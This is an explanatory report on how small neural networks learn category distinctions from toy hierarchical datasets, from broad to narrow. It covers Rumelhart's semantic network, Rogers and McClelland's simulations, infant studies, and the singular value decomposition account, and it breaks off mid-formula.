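# Toy hierarchical datasets and the order in which neural networks learn distinctions

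## The question and a four-item example

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. The examples usually contain many distinctions at once, as when facts about living things separate animals from plants, birds from fish, and canaries from robins. Under standard conditions, small networks fairly consistently learn to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last, although they could in principle learn these distinctions in any order or all together. The learning often happens in sudden steps, with long periods of little change in between. To study which distinction a network learns first, and why, researchers use toy hierarchical datasets, which are invented datasets of a few items whose properties follow a tree of categories.

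The tasks come from psychologists' models of how children acquire concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) note in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* that infants generally tell plants from animals before they tell birds from fish, and that they can change little for a long time and then improve quickly. Machine learning theorists have since taken up the question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey the networks simple enough to solve on paper and find that many of them learn some components of their task before others.

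The experimenter knows the exact structure of a toy dataset of four living things, having written it, whereas nobody can write down the true structure of a large language model's training data. Simon and colleagues point out that very little about training is hidden, even in big networks, since researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value. The difficulty is complexity, and a good part of it is in the data. With a toy dataset, when a network groups the canary with the salmon, the experimenter can check whether that grouping is really in the data. The network has a few hundred weights at most, so a person can look at all of them. A training run takes seconds, so the experimenter can repeat it with one thing changed (no hidden layer, say, or larger starting weights) and see whether the network still learns the distinctions in the same order.

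An obvious weakness of toy datasets is that someone chose the data by hand. Saxe and colleagues raise this problem with earlier simulations, which used a larger handmade dataset and made it hard to tell which aspects of the data produced the result. Simon and colleagues expect a theory fitted to realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and presumably a theory fitted to small cases can also fail in realistic networks. An order of learning found with four items is therefore only a hypothesis about large networks until someone tests it on them.

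### How a small network learns

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number called its activation. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Each connection multiplies the activation it carries by a number called its weight, and the receiving unit adds up the results. In a linear network, that is all a unit does. Most practical networks also add a constant to the total and then apply a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The running example needs neither addition, but *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains both for complete beginners.

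That example comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network has 4 input units, one for each item, and 7 output units, one for each feature it must predict. Between them sits a hidden layer of 16 units. This makes 64 weights from input to hidden layer and 112 from hidden layer to output, 176 in all. If $x$ is the input, $W_1$ the first set of weights and $W_2$ the second, the network computes

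$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h,$$

where $h$ is the pattern of activity in the hidden layer and $\hat{y}$ the list of seven predictions. The pattern $h$ is the item's hidden representation. Nobody assigns the 16 hidden units a meaning in advance. Training sets their weights, and if a human later finds that some combination of them separates animals from plants, that is a discovery about the trained network.

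Donner and colleagues follow common usage in calling a network with one hidden layer "shallow". In research on toy hierarchies, however, the same network counts as deep, and "shallow" means that the inputs connect directly to the outputs.

The inputs are one-hot lists. The canary is (1, 0, 0, 0), the salmon (0, 1, 0, 0), the oak (0, 0, 1, 0) and the rose (0, 0, 0, 1). Any two lists differ in exactly two places, so the canary's input is no more similar to the salmon's than to the oak's. Any grouping that appears in the hidden layer must therefore come from the features. One-hot input also makes hidden representations easy to find, because each item's representation is the 16 weights leaving its input unit.

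Inputs in real perception are not fully distinct, since a canary looks more like a robin than like an oak. Saxe and colleagues said in 2013 that fully distinct inputs are unlikely in any natural domain. They kept the assumption because the earlier simulations they wanted to explain had used it, and because those simulations showed the same broad-to-narrow pattern when the inputs did resemble one another. Any code whose input patterns are at right angles to one another and of equal length gives exactly the same time course of learning as one-hot inputs.

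Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Here it is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each prediction and the correct value. The training data do not change, so the loss depends only on the weights, as in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a multiplier, controls the size of each move. One pass through all the items is an epoch, and training runs for many epochs.

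Suppose that partway through training the network receives the canary and outputs 0.1 for "can fly", where the correct value is 1, so the error is 0.9. If a hidden unit's activation for the canary is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight from that unit to the "can fly" output increases in this step by 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.0045. The weights into the hidden layer also change, by an amount that depends on the errors at all seven outputs, each multiplied by the weight that links the hidden unit to that output. Passing errors back in this way is called backpropagation.

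During such a step, only 16 of the first 64 weights can change, the ones leaving the canary's input unit, because the other three inputs are zero. The 112 weights after the hidden layer are shared by all four items, so a correction made for the canary also shifts the predictions for the salmon. The more alike the two hidden representations are, the larger this shift is.

### The dataset

The supplement to the 2018 paper gives the data for the simulation as a table of ones and zeros. With the features named, it reads:

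| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The supplement prints the whole table multiplied by a constant. That changes how fast the network learns but not the order.)

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) use the same example to introduce the theory in *Make Haste Slowly*. They describe a dataset in which everything grows, animals move, plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own. The tree has a top node for living things, two nodes below it for animals and plants, and four leaves for the items. Each of the seven nodes has one feature.

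The tree exists only in how the features overlap, since no row of the table is labelled "animal". The canary and the salmon differ in two of the seven features, flying and swimming. The canary and the oak differ in four, which are moving, roots, flying and bark. Every other pair also differs in two features if the items share a branch and four if they don't. To learn the table, a network must learn 28 ones and zeros. The category structure is a regularity in those numbers that the network may or may not exploit as it learns.

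In a category tree such as this one, each item belongs to the categories above it, so a canary is an animal and a living thing, and items under the same branch share features. A part hierarchy instead divides a whole into pieces, which need not resemble each other. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), for example, breaks a picture of a snow leopard into features and those features into sub-features.

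Using one feature per node is a simplification, since animals share much more than movement. Saxe and colleagues explained in 2013 that each property stands in for a cluster of properties that occur together in nature. Their 2013 version had only five features. It lacked "can grow" and "has roots", so the oak and the rose had nothing in common except that neither could move. The main text of the 2018 paper also describes five properties, but the supplement has two extra rows.

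*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) still uses this design, in a larger version with 8 items, 15 features (again the number of nodes in the tree) and 50 hidden units. The added level separates mammals from birds.

### What broad before narrow looks like

Any of these networks will reproduce its table almost perfectly if trained long enough, but a lookup table would do as well. This report is therefore about the order in which each network learns the distinctions in its table.

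A network's outputs show which distinctions it has learned. It has learned to distinguish animals from plants when its output for "can move" is high for the canary and the salmon and low for the oak and the rose, with the reverse for "has roots". It has learned to distinguish the canary from the salmon when "can fly" is high for the canary and low for the salmon, with the reverse for "can swim". A network can learn the first distinction without the second, in which case it gives the canary and the salmon identical predictions that are recognisably those for an animal.

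The next table shows the network's outputs for the canary at four moments. The numbers are calculated from the dataset, assuming that the network finishes learning each distinction before it starts the next. The bottom row gives the total squared error over all four items.

| Output for the canary | At the start | Average learned | Animal versus plant learned | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
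| can move | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| has roots | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| can fly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| can swim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| *Squared error, all items* | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Training begins from very small random weights, so every output starts close to zero. The network first learns to output the average of the four items for every input. All four items grow, so its output for "can grow" is already correct. Half of them move, so its output for "can move" is 0.5 for both the canary and the oak.

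Next, the network learns to distinguish animals from plants. Its seven outputs for the canary become the average of the correct outputs for the two animals, and so do its outputs for the salmon. Both animals get 1 for moving, 0 for roots, bark and petals, and 0.5 for flying and for swimming. The salmon's output for "can fly" has risen from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5, although no example pairs a salmon with flight, and it must later fall back to 0. Finally, the network learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. It learns both distinctions at about the same time because the two pairs have the same structure in the data.

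In a real run, each distinction begins to grow before the previous one has quite finished, so the outputs pass near the intermediate values in the columns without settling at them.

The hidden layer goes through matching changes. Each item's hidden representation is a list of 16 numbers, or a point in 16-dimensional space. At the start, all four points lie almost on top of one another near zero. They move away from zero together while the network learns the average. Then the cluster splits in two, with the canary and the salmon on one side and the oak and the rose on the other, and finally each pair splits into its two members. This sequence of splits is called progressive differentiation. Even at the end of training, the canary's point is closer to the salmon's than to the oak's, so the distances between the points reflect the tree, although the input contained none of that structure.

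The points have 16 dimensions, so researchers plot them in two using multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. As training proceeds, the items trace paths that split first at the broad distinction and then at the narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues show two such plots side by side, and the two look much alike. One comes from an older simulation with nonlinear units and a richer set of plants and animals, and the other comes from their equations for a linear network learning a category tree.

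In the opposite order, the "can fly" outputs for the canary and the salmon would diverge while "can move" was still at 0.5 for all four items. The table alone neither rules out this order nor forces the broad distinction to come first, as the shallow network shows. That network has 28 weights, one for each cell of the table, so correcting one cell doesn't affect the other 27. When it is trained on the same four items from near-zero weights, its "can move" and "can fly" outputs for the canary rise together and reach 0.5 at the same time. It ends with the same correct answers but learns them in almost no order. A network with a hidden layer behaves differently because the two sets of weights on either side of that layer depend on each other as they grow.

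## The Rumelhart network and its early simulations

The four-item network is a smaller version of one that the psychologist David Rumelhart described in 1990, and again with Peter Todd in 1993. Rumelhart wanted to show that a neural network could hold the same facts as an earlier model of human memory without storing any categories. The order in which the network learned those facts was not his focus. James McClelland, who later worked with Saxe on the four-item example, noticed that this order resembled the way children's concepts develop, and began to treat the network as a theory of how people acquire knowledge.

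### A tree of stored facts

The earlier model comes from Ross Quillian, who proposed in 1968 that people store their concepts in a tree and store each fact at the highest point where it holds. "Can grow" belongs with living thing, "has skin" with animal, "can fly" with bird and "can sing" with canary. Links labelled "is a" run from canary up to bird, animal and living thing. To work out whether a canary has skin, people start at canary and follow the links upward until they find the fact. This saves space, because they don't have to store "has skin" separately for canaries, robins and salmon. It also lets anyone who attaches a new species to "fish" infer immediately that it swims.

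Allan Collins and Quillian tested the idea in 1969 by timing how quickly people confirmed statements. If each link takes time to follow, people should take less time to confirm that a canary can sing than that it has skin, and in the first experiments they did. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) review later findings that response times also depended on how typical a feature was, how frequent it was and how closely it went with other features. Once experimenters controlled for these, the advantage of specific facts could disappear. Some comparisons even contradicted the prediction. For example, people take less time to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that it is a bird, although "bird" is closer to "chicken" in the tree.

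Exceptions are also a problem for the idea that memory is built from categories. Most animals can't fly, most birds can, and chickens can't, so a person's answer about whether a chicken can fly depends on which category they consult. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland use this example to ask how people would choose the right category, and how they would determine which categories to store.

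Researchers kept the tree despite these problems, partly because it seemed to explain semantic dementia, a disease in which patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are while other abilities hold up fairly well. Elizabeth Warrington observed in 1975 that these patients lose specific facts before general ones, and suggested that children acquire concepts in the opposite order, from the top of the tree down. Any replacement for the tree had to account for both the order of loss and the order of acquisition.

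### From Hinton's family trees to Rumelhart's network

Geoffrey Hinton proposed an alternative in 1981, a network in which related things produce similar patterns of activity. If the network has stored that Clyde, an elephant, is grey, and Elmer's pattern resembles Clyde's, it will also fill in grey for Elmer's colour. It needs no entry for elephants in general. But Hinton had to design the patterns by hand, which left open where they might come from.

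By 1986 backpropagation was available, and Hinton used it to let a network learn its own patterns. The data were two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with three generations. Given a person and a relation, such as Colin and father, the network had to output the right relative, in this case James. Every person had a separate unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's generation or family. After training, the network gave the right output for every example in the training set and for some that Hinton had left out. The English and Italian grandchildren ended up with nearly the same internal pattern, although they shared only their position in the family relations and had no input or output units in common.

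Rumelhart simplified Hinton's design and applied it to Quillian's tree. The dataset has eight items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. There are 36 features, including names, and the network must predict them in answer to four kinds of question, which the model calls relations. For the canary, the correct answers are:

| Relation | Correct outputs for the canary |
|---|---|
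| is a | canary, bird, animal, living thing |
| is | yellow, living |
| can | grow, move, fly, sing |
| has | skin, wings, feathers |

Eight items and four relations make 32 training examples, each of which turns on one item unit and one relation unit. The item unit feeds a "representation layer" of eight units, which receives no other input. The representation layer and the relation unit together feed a second layer, which Rumelhart called the hidden layer, and that layer feeds the outputs. The item's hidden representation, in the sense used for the four-item network, is its pattern on the representation layer. Because the relation enters after this layer, the network must use the same pattern for all four relations.

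Unlike the four-item network, Rumelhart's is nonlinear. The constant added to each unit's total is −2, which keeps the unit mostly off when nothing arrives, and the nonlinear function converts the result $n$ into an activation between 0 and 1:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-n}}.$$

To test whether the trained network could do what Quillian's tree did, Rumelhart introduced a sparrow, with only the information that it is a bird. He froze all the weights, started with a neutral pattern on the representation layer, and adjusted that pattern until the output for "bird" was as close to correct as possible. He then asked the other three questions about the pattern. The outputs for wings, feathers, growing and flying came on strongly, while "is red" and "can sing", each true of only one of the two known birds, came on partly. These outputs arose because the sparrow's pattern lay close to those of the robin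 and the canary, since the network had no node for birds from which to inherit the facts.

### Simulation 3.1

Rogers and McClelland retrained this network to study the order in which it learned distinctions, repeating a simulation that McClelland had published with two colleagues in 1995. They started the weights at random values with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.9. Each epoch presented all 32 examples in a new random order, and the weights changed slightly after each example. At several points they paused training, switched on each item in turn and recorded its pattern on the representation layer. They then ran a clustering program, which repeatedly joins the most similar patterns to build a tree.

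At epoch 50 the eight patterns were nearly identical, and the little structure in the cluster tree was random. By epoch 100 all the plants were on one branch and all the animals on the other, but the plants were not yet grouped sensibly, with the oak closer to the rose than to the pine. By epoch 150 the trees had separated from the flowers and the birds from the fish, and the cluster tree matched Quillian's.

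The outputs took much longer. It took about 1,500 epochs for every correct output to rise above 0.6, and training ran for 3,500 epochs to bring every output within 0.1 of its target. For the canary, "can move" rose first, then "has wings", then "can sing".

These curves help to rule out the explanation that the network simply learns common features first. The network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though three items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings. The curve for "is yellow" rose at about the same time as the curve for "can sing", a feature that only the canary has.

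### Coherent covariation

Rogers and McClelland's explanation is that wings occur with feathers, flight and the name "bird", whereas yellow doesn't reliably occur with any other feature. They use the term "coherent covariation" for a whole set of features being present together, and absent together, across many items.

In their account, all eight items have almost the same hidden representation at first, so a correction for one carries over to the rest. "Can grow" is true of everything, so every example pushes its weights the same way, and the network learns it almost at once. For "can move", the four animals push the weights up and the four plants push them down, and the pushes nearly cancel. The same happens with "has roots" and every other feature that divides the items.

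The cancellation isn't perfect, because the items' representations differ very slightly and the weights into the representation layer are also changing. The errors for moving, skin and the name "animal" all push the animals' representations in one direction, while the errors for roots and the name "plant" push the plants' in the other. Each push is weak, but together they slowly separate the two groups. The network can then raise the "can move" output for the animals without raising it for the plants.

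An error has little effect on the hidden representations until the weights it passes back through have begun to use the difference between animals and plants. As the weights for "can move" grow, the remaining errors on that output separate the animal and plant representations faster, which makes the output easier to correct. The representations therefore change slowly for a long time and then quickly.

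Meanwhile, the birds and the fish still have nearly the same representation. Training on the canary and the robin raises the weights for "can fly", while training on the salmon and the sunfish lowers them, so the output stays near the middle for all four. The features that separate birds from fish also vary together, but they involve fewer items and features, so the two groups' representations take longer to move apart. The canary and the robin then separate in the same way.

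"Can grow" has almost no effect on the hidden representations, because its errors push every item the same way. Rogers and McClelland suggest that something similar might explain why very young infants seem to know facts true of all objects, such as that unsupported things fall. Researchers often take such knowledge to be innate, but infants could learn it very quickly if they start out representing all objects alike.

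Coherence was measured by calculating how strongly every pair of features varies together across the eight items. The resulting table was then broken down into independent patterns called eigenvectors, ordered from strongest to weakest. The first pattern separated plants from animals, the second birds from fish, and the third trees from flowers. The fourth separated red items from yellow ones, and the next three separated individual items. The eighth contained nothing systematic, because eight items can differ from their average in at most seven independent ways. This ranking matches the order in which the network split its representations, but it gave no way to calculate when each split would happen. Saxe and colleagues later calculated the timing for linear networks, using the closely related singular value decomposition.

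The account also implies that a category is not learned early just because it is broad. A category whose members have little in common, such as toys or tools, should separate from others late, even if it has many members. Rogers and McClelland draw this conclusion for both infants and networks, which makes the theory easier to refute than a general rule that children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

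### Damage to a trained network

Dementia raised the question of whether the same network would lose its knowledge in the reverse order. One patient, J. L., was asked to name drawings of birds on four occasions between September 1991 and March 1993. J. L. called the eagle a "duck" at first, then a "bird" twice and finally a "horse". J. L. named the swan correctly at first, then called it a "bird" twice and finally an "animal". The answers became more general as the disease advanced, and even the wrong ones nearly always named animals.

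To imitate this, Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights between the items and the representation layer of the trained network, measured the outputs, restored the weights and repeated the procedure 50 times at each level of noise. The average outputs for three features of the canary were:

| Amount of noise | can sing | has wings | can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
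| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Damage removes specific distinctions before general ones because of where the trained network has placed the items in the space of possible representations. "Can move" is correct across a large region containing four items, while "can sing" is correct only at one point and just around it. A small shift takes the canary out of the singing region but leaves it among the animals. On this account, the order of loss depends on the final arrangement rather than the order of learning, so a network that learned its distinctions in a different order but ended with the same arrangement would presumably lose them in the same way.

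A weakness of this first simulation is that the network received more training on general names than on specific ones. "Plant" was a correct answer for four items in every epoch and "pine" for only one. A later simulation corrected for this by using general names a third as often as names like "bird" and "tree", and general names still survived damage best.

That simulation used a larger dataset of 21 items: four trees, four flowers, four birds, four fish and five land animals (dog, cat, mouse, goat and pig). In a group of only two items, both are equally far from the group's average, so neither can be more typical. The larger dataset has a penguin, which swims and doesn't fly, among three more typical birds, and the pine is the least typical tree.

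### The order in which children acquire concepts

McClelland's interest in the order of learning came from a 1979 study by Frank Keil. Keil asked children from kindergarten to sixth grade whether statements were silly, for example that a rock could be an hour long or that a pig could be sorry. If a child accepted the same descriptions for two things, Keil put both on the same branch of a tree. One kindergartner accepted that a recess could be heavy, as a chair or milk could. That child's tree had fewer branches than those of older children. The published examples come from different children at each age, so they do not show how any one child's tree changed.

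In a 1993 study, Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough let each infant handle a series of toy birds for 15 seconds apiece, then offered a new bird and a toy plane. Infants tend to spend longer on whatever seems new to them. Nine-month-olds preferred the plane, although the experimenters had tried to pick a new bird that looked less like the earlier birds than the plane did. For finer distinctions, such as dogs versus horses, infants did not show a similar preference until 12 months.

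Critics suspected that the infants were still judging by appearance. Sabina Pauen tested this in experiments published in 2002, using toy animals and toy furniture made to resemble each other. The animals' eyes, for example, were physically the same as the knobs on the furniture. Eleven-month-olds told the two kinds apart as readily as another group did with realistic toys. Pauen also found the broad distinction at both 10 and 11 months, but a significant effect for a narrower one only at 11 months.

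Other evidence conflicts with the broad-to-narrow order. Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, discuss experiments by Paul Quinn and others in which infants only three or four months old look at a series of cat photographs. The infants lose interest, stay uninterested when a new cat appears, and look again when shown a dog. Cat versus dog is a narrow distinction, and these infants are younger than any who have passed the tests with toys. Mandler replies that such tasks measure what infants can see, not what they understand about kinds of things. If so, the broad-to-narrow order applies only to distinctions that infants can't make by appearance alone. David Rakison offers another explanation, that infants attend to large moving parts. In his experiments, 12-month-olds treated cows with wheels like vehicles and trucks with legs like animals.

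Rogers and McClelland propose that legs and wheels may matter to infants because so many other features come with them. They simulated the toy task to show that a network can learn such a preference. After some training, the network formed representations of four unfamiliar birds, then of a fifth bird and a fish. They chose the features so that the fish had more in common with the four birds than the fifth bird did. The only feature the fifth bird shared with all four was wings. The network still grouped it with the other birds, because wings had occurred with many other features during training. Early in training, the network's representations separated the birds from a flower but not from a fish. Later, they separated the birds from both.

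This shows that coherent covariation could produce the infants' behaviour, but not that it does, as the authors acknowledge. Their mechanism is compatible with most of the rival explanations, so it is hard to test against them.

### Why children say "dog" before "animal"

Children's first words seem to contradict the idea that broad distinctions are learned first. Children learn "dog", "bird" and "tree" before broader words such as "animal" and "plant", and before narrower ones such as "robin" and "oak". Psychologists call these intermediate categories the basic level, and many have taken the early words as a sign that children learn basic-level concepts first.

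Rogers and McClelland reply that the order of names partly reflects how often children hear them. They counted nouns in recordings of two mothers talking to their children, Adam and Sarah, from a study Roger Brown published in 1973. Adam's mother used the most common basic names in every category more often than the general name. General names other than "animal" were rare or absent, and of 40 specific names, such as "robin" and "oak", only three appeared.

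They then trained the 21-item network with each basic name appearing three times as often as each general or specific one. They took the network's name for an item to be the most specific one whose output exceeded 0.7. At epoch 200, no name passed this threshold. At epoch 2,000, the network produced the basic name for all 16 birds, fish, trees and flowers, and by epoch 8,000 it produced the specific name. Yet the hidden representations split into plants and animals first. A network can therefore separate animals from plants early in training but produce the word "animal" late, and the same may be true of children.

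Eleanor Rosch had argued in 1976 that frequency can't fully explain the advantage of basic names, since some general names are more common. Her counts came from written texts, which are a poor guide to what toddlers hear. But when Rogers and McClelland made all names equally frequent, a small advantage for basic names remained early in training, then disappeared after about 2,000 epochs. It was larger for typical items. The network learned "bird" before "sparrow" for the sparrow, but "penguin" before "bird" for the penguin. Between epochs 2,400 and 3,000, every bird except the penguin passed the threshold for "bird". Young children may similarly refuse to call a football a ball.

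Similarity explains this remaining effect, since a name for a tight cluster of items is easier to learn than a name for a scattered group or one that distinguishes a single member from the rest of its cluster. Rogers and McClelland add that children start to talk only after they have separated the middle-sized categories, so they already have these clusters when they begin to learn the names.

### Objections

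Many readers objected to features such as "has skin" and "is living", which came from Quillian's tree, because an infant cannot see that something is living. The reply is that the labels make no difference. The network would learn in exactly the same way if every item and feature had an arbitrary code for a name, because only which features the items share matters. "Has skin" could be replaced with "has eyes", and "has roots" with "has underground parts".

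That deals with the labels but not with the choice of overlap. Whoever writes the table decides how many features separate plants from animals and how many separate red things from yellow ones, and coherent covariation depends on those numbers. Rogers and McClelland concede that leaving a feature out amounts to giving it no salience, and that the model is only as good as the match between its training set and a child's surroundings. They tried several datasets and did not claim that any was realistic. Their results therefore explain why a network learns broad distinctions first when the data have this structure, but they do not establish whether a child's experience has it.

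Some psychologists raised a more theoretical objection, that learned associations can't be enough because the world contains far too many correlations. Washing machines are nearly all white and so are polar bears, for example, but whiteness seems to matter only for the bears. On this view, children need an intuitive theory of causes, perhaps partly innate, to tell them which features matter. Typical evidence comes from a 1991 experiment by Jason Macario. Children who heard that a toy alligator liked to eat a wax object expected it to like others of the same colour, but those who heard that it liked to play with the object went by shape. Apparently a child must know what kind of thing an object is before judging which of its features matter.

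Rogers and McClelland (2000), in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, set up the 21-item dataset so that different features mattered for plants and animals. Trees were large and flowers small, but either could be bright or dull. Birds were bright and fish dull, but either could be large or small. After training, they presented the network with four new objects that combined the two sizes with the two levels of brightness. When the objects also had roots, the network grouped them by size. When they had skin instead, it grouped them by brightness. The network had learned which feature mattered for each kind of thing from the data, without a programmed rule.

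So a network can learn which features matter where, which was one of the main abilities that intuitive theories were supposed to explain. The simulations are much weaker evidence that a network can learn causes. In these datasets wings and flight occur together, but no example shows what happens to a bird's flight if it loses its wings. A child who expects that bird to be unable to fly is using knowledge that the datasets don't contain.

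The experimenter also builds in the four relations, deciding that "can" and "has" are different questions and giving each its own unit. Rogers and McClelland treat these units as stand-ins for situations, such as watching what an animal does or hearing someone name it. In later work, they had networks learn how the relations resemble one another. The relations affect how the network generalizes. When Rogers and McClelland taught the trained 21-item network that a maple "can queem", a made-up ability, it extended the new fact to all the plants. When they taught it that a maple "has a queem", it extended the fact only to the trees. Earlier in training, it had extended such facts to all the plants regardless of the relation. The relations are not needed to produce the order of learning, however, since the four-item network has none and shows the same order.

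Some psychologists reject this approach in favour of structured probabilistic models, in which a learner compares candidate structures, such as different trees, and selects the one most likely to have produced the data. Such a model can represent a category tree directly, but someone has to specify the possible structures and how plausible each is to begin with. Rogers and McClelland point out that their network never compares alternatives. It has one set of weights, which each experience changes slightly. The broad-to-narrow order results from that gradual change, whereas a learner free to search for the best structure by any method could in principle find the whole tree at once.

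## How a category tree sets the strength of each distinction

The singular value decomposition (SVD) calculates Rogers and McClelland's coherent covariation exactly. It writes the table of items and features as a sum of independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength called its singular value. As Jarvis and colleagues note, the modes and their strengths depend only on the dataset's statistics, so anyone can work them out before building a network. A network with a hidden layer learns strong modes before weak ones.

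### The modes of the four-item table

Let $Y$ be the table of four items, with a row for each of the seven features and a column for each item. The SVD writes it as

$$Y = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T},$$

where $s_\alpha$ is the singular value of mode $\alpha$. The vector $v^\alpha$ has one number per item and gives the item's position on the distinction, such as how far towards the animal end the canary lies. The vector $u^\alpha$ has one number per feature and gives the features that go with each end. Saxe and colleagues call them the object analyzer and the feature synthesizer. Both have length 1, so the singular value alone sets the size of the mode.

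You can find the modes by hand by counting how many features each pair of items shares. The canary has three features. It shares two with the salmon (growing and moving) and one with each plant (growing).

| Shared features | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The item vectors are the eigenvectors of this overlap table, which means that multiplying one of them by the table only rescales it. The scaling factor is the squared singular value. For animal versus plant, give the two animals +1 and the two plants −1. The canary's row then yields 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the other rows also yield 3 or −3, so the factor is 3. The other modes work in the same way:

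| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Squared singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | + | + | + | + | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Animal versus plant | + | + | − | − | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Canary versus salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The singular values are about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, the number of ones in the dataset. When the network learns a mode, the total squared error falls by the square of that mode's singular value. By a standard theorem, the strongest modes leave the smallest squared error possible for a sum of that many patterns.

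In the feature vector for animal versus plant, moving has a large positive value and roots an equally large negative one. Flying and swimming have half the value of moving, because each belongs to only one of the two animals. Growing has a value of zero. The canary's correct value for "can fly" is 1, the sum of 0.25 from the average, 0.25 from animal versus plant and 0.5 from canary versus salmon. For the salmon, the last term is −0.5, so the total is 0.

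Each vector of a mode determines the other:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_m u_m Y_{mi}, \qquad u_m = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i v_i Y_{mi}.$$

An item's position is a weighted sum of its features, and a feature's weight is a weighted sum over the items that have it. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as the size of $v_i$. On a bird–fish distinction, a sparrow would lie further towards the bird end than a penguin. The SVD also addresses an old complaint about theories of categories, that one must know which items are birds to find the features that matter for birds, but must know those features to identify the birds. It determines the item positions and feature weights together from the whole table.

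The strongest distinction depends on the exact features and values in the table. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues listed animal versus plant as the strongest distinction for their five-feature version. But if that table is filled with ones and zeros, the strongest mode has positive values for the canary and the salmon and zeros for the oak and the rose, so it picks out animals without contrasting them with plants. The contrast appears only if the table includes the two missing features, "has roots" and "can grow", or uses −1 for things that cannot move.

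### Why broad distinctions are stronger

The calculation above follows a general rule for regular trees, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli give in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2019 journal version of their theory. The squared singular value of a split is the sum of any item's overlaps with everything on its own side of the split, minus the sum of its overlaps with everything in one group on the other side. Features that both sides share cancel out.

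What remains are the features that belong to the item's own side, each counted once for every item that has it. For the canary on the animal–plant split, "can move" counts twice (for the canary and the salmon) and "can fly" once, which makes 3. On the canary–salmon split only "can fly" remains. In the larger dataset of *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, with 8 items and 15 features, the squared singular values are:

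| Mode | Squared singular value |
|---|---|
| All items alike | 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 |
| Broadest split | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Middle splits | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Narrowest splits | 1 |

A broad split therefore has all the strength of a narrower split, plus the strength added by the features that define the broad category. Adding features unique to individual items can't reverse this order as long as every item gets the same number. If each of the four items had 100 features of its own, the squared singular values would be 106, 102, 100 and 100, which are in the same order but nearly equal.

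### Generating features at random

In these tables, the author decides which feature belongs to which node. To get results for a whole class of datasets, Saxe and colleagues used a random process called branching diffusion, which Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum had proposed in 2004. It imitates a trait passing down an evolutionary tree and runs separately for each feature. A coin flip sets the root of the tree to +1 or −1. Every node below copies its parent's value, except with a small probability $e$, when it takes the opposite value. The values at the bottom of the tree are the items' values for that feature.

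For example, "can move" might start as +1 at the root, flip on the branch to the plants, and not flip again, which leaves both animals at +1 and both plants at -1. With four items and $e = 0.1$, only about 13% of features divide the animals from the plants in this way. About 54% have the same value for every item, 30% single out one item, and the other 3% cut across the tree, for instance by grouping the canary with the rose.

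With enough features, however, the overlap between two items depends only on how far back their last common ancestor is. Overlap here means the average product of their feature values, so it is 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. Number the $D$ levels of the tree from 0 at the root to $D-1$ at the items. If the last common ancestor is at level $k$, the path from one item up to it and down to the other has $2(D-1-k)$ branches. Each branch multiplies the expected agreement by $1-2e$, so the overlap is

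$$q_k = (1-2e)^{2(D-1-k)}.$$

In the example, the canary and the salmon have an overlap of 0.64, and the canary and the oak 0.41. The strengths follow from these overlaps. If the tree has $P$ items and $M_k$ nodes at level $k$, and every node at a given level has the same number of branches, the eigenvalue for level $l$ is

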